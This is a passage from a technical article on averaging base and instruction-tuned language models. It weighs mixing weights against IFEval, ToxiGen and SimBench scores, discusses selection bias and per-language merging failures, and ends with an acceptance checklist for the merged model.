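If the developer accepts losses of up to 10 points on IFEval and 3 on MATH, α = 0.8 also qualifies, but it lowers calibration error by only another 0.035. It exceeds the IFEval minimum by just 0.02 points. IFEval scores move in steps of about 0.18 points, which implies roughly 540 prompts, so one more failed prompt would have disqualified it.

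Even the result at α = 0.9 is uncertain, because its IFEval loss of 0.9 points is a net difference of only five prompts out of 540. If the averaged and tuned models had different outcomes on 60 prompts, the standard error of that difference would be about √60/540, or 1.4 points, and a true loss of 3 points would be quite possible. A developer who needs to be confident that the loss is below 2 points would have to test on more prompts.

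A finer sweep between 0.9 and 1 would be worthwhile, because calibration error falls more than twice as much in that step as in a typical one. But the ToxiGen score also drops from 86.4 to 58.2 in the same step. If the developer requires a ToxiGen score of at least 80, no average in the sweep qualifies, and the best option is the tuned model, perhaps with temperature scaling. The ToxiGen test may be unreliable, so it makes sense to investigate the drop before waiving the requirement.

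The table leaves out much of what an assistant needs. The developer should also measure:

- refusals of harmful requests and of harmless ones that sound dangerous, using full written answers
- whether the model drops correct answers when a user objects
- whether it stops when it has finished, using the chat template that customers will use
- calibration in free text
- maths without worked examples, since Hu and colleagues put four in each MATH prompt and most users supply none

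### A tool that predicts how people's answers divide

A survey researcher might want a model to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer. The model would need to follow instructions only well enough to state its estimates in a usable form. The natural benchmark for choosing α is SimBench, on which the best averaged Gemma-3-12B model beat both original models. Hu and colleagues report that model's score but not its α, so the researcher would have to repeat the sweep.

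MMLU-Pro accuracy can't replace SimBench scores for choosing α. Hu, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the two across eight models, but Gemma's base model beats the tuned one on MMLU-Pro and does far worse on SimBench. Calibration error on exam questions is no better a substitute, since a model's confidence can match its accuracy even if the model predicts poorly how often people disagree.

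The best α probably depends on how divided people are. Hu, Baumann and colleagues measured division by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly among the options. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. It stopped helping at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76% to 24% when there are two options, and lowered the score above that. A tool for closely contested questions may therefore need a lower α than one for questions with a clear majority.

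Their statistical analysis also suggests how much averaging might gain. It splits tuning's effect into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from better instruction following, and a loss of 1.7 points from narrower predictions. An average that kept all of the gain and removed the loss would beat the tuned model by 1.7 points, close to the 2.2 points that Gemma's best average gained. This estimate is rough because the split relies on a simple linear model and combines many model families.

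For smaller models, the unmixed base model is worth considering. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 13.8 as a base model, −20.5 (worse than assuming an even split) after SFT, and 9.6 in its released form. The SFT checkpoint therefore looks like a poor one to start from, although it may just have been bad at writing out percentages.

A reasonable minimum is for the tool to predict answers better than an even split across the options, on every type of question it will face. Even the best models in the SimBench study often failed to do so on questions about conspiracy beliefs, manipulativeness and humour. The researcher should also test the groups of interest separately. On questions chosen because groups answer them differently, prediction scores were about 10 points lower for groups defined by religious practice than for the general population, and about 1 point lower for groups defined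 by gender.

Survey questions are the wrong test if the tool is meant to predict bargaining or other repeated interactions, because Shapira and colleagues found that base models do better in games with several rounds. However, they compared models by correlation, which is insensitive to overconfidence. If the acceptance rates for three offers are 40%, 50% and 60%, predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% correlate perfectly with them, but SimBench's measure of distance would penalise those predictions.

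### Errors in choosing α

Hu and colleagues choose the mixing weight α using the same benchmark questions on which they report the averaged model's score. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If nine averages were equally good and each GPQA score had an independent standard error of 1.4 points, the highest score would be about 2 points above the true level. The real bias should be smaller, because all the models answer the same questions and their errors are correlated, but Gemma-3-12B's reported gain on GPQA was only 1.1 points. Choosing α on one set of questions and reporting results on another would avoid this bias.

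A good benchmark average can hide failures on individual tasks or languages. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) merged instruction-tuned models with base models that they had trained further on Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish text. With Qwen3-8B, the Breadcrumbs method, which discards the smallest and largest weight changes, averaged 60.6% across benchmarks, within 0.2 points of the best of four methods. But its translations scored only 0.1 BLEU into Basque and 0.6 into Catalan, compared with 9.4 and 31.3 for linear merging. Its translations into Spanish were almost normal, at 22.6. It also scored 36.9% on IFEval, about half the best method's 73.6%. Setting minimum scores for each task and language would have caught these failures.

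Linear merging had a milder version of the same problem. For Spanish, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's benchmark average from 68.2% to 68.9% but lowered its IFEval score from 63.8% to 50.1%. Valero and colleagues also found that the best proportion varied by language, so an α chosen for English may be wrong for other languages.

Shapira and colleagues compared the original base and tuned models under different prompts. When each model received its usual format, base models won 9.7 times as often as tuned ones. The ratio fell to 5.0 with identical plain prompts and to 5.3 with identical chat templates. The difference in format had therefore nearly doubled the base models' apparent advantage.

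Choosing an answer format is harder in a sweep, because there is no obvious α at which to switch from one format to the other. SimBench reads token probabilities from base models but asks tuned models to write out percentages, because reading token probabilities from tuned models often gave scores far below zero. The fairest solution is to test every α with both formats.

Researchers reading token probabilities should also check how much probability the model puts on the permitted answers. If a model gives "accept" 2% and "reject" 1%, rescaling them to sum to 100% gives a 67% chance of accepting, based on only 3% of the model's probability. Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% on the permitted answers.

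An averaged model needs its own safety test, because a test passed at α = 1 applies to different weights. Gemma's drop on ToxiGen suggests that an average can be about as helpful as the tuned model but less safe. The new test also needs enough prompts to catch rare failures. If a model fails none of n independent prompts, its failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so a clean result on 300 prompts rules out only failure rates above about 1%.

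### An acceptance checklist

The mixed model should go through the same checks as any new model:

1. Record both checkpoints, the merging method, α and the numerical precision. Test the exact file that users will run.
2. Write down the target and every minimum before the sweep.
3. Test both original models and all the averages with the same prompts and sampling settings.
4. Choose α on one set of questions and confirm the choice on another.
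5. Check each minimum separately, and for each language or group that matters.
6. Compare the chosen α with its neighbours. If its score is far above both, suspect noise.
7. Run all the safety tests again on the chosen model, including harmful requests that need a written answer.
8. Compare it with simpler options, such as temperature scaling or the unmixed starting checkpoint, and with replay if the pre-training text is available.
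9. Reject the average if it misses any minimum, and repeat the tests if either checkpoint, α or the precision changes.
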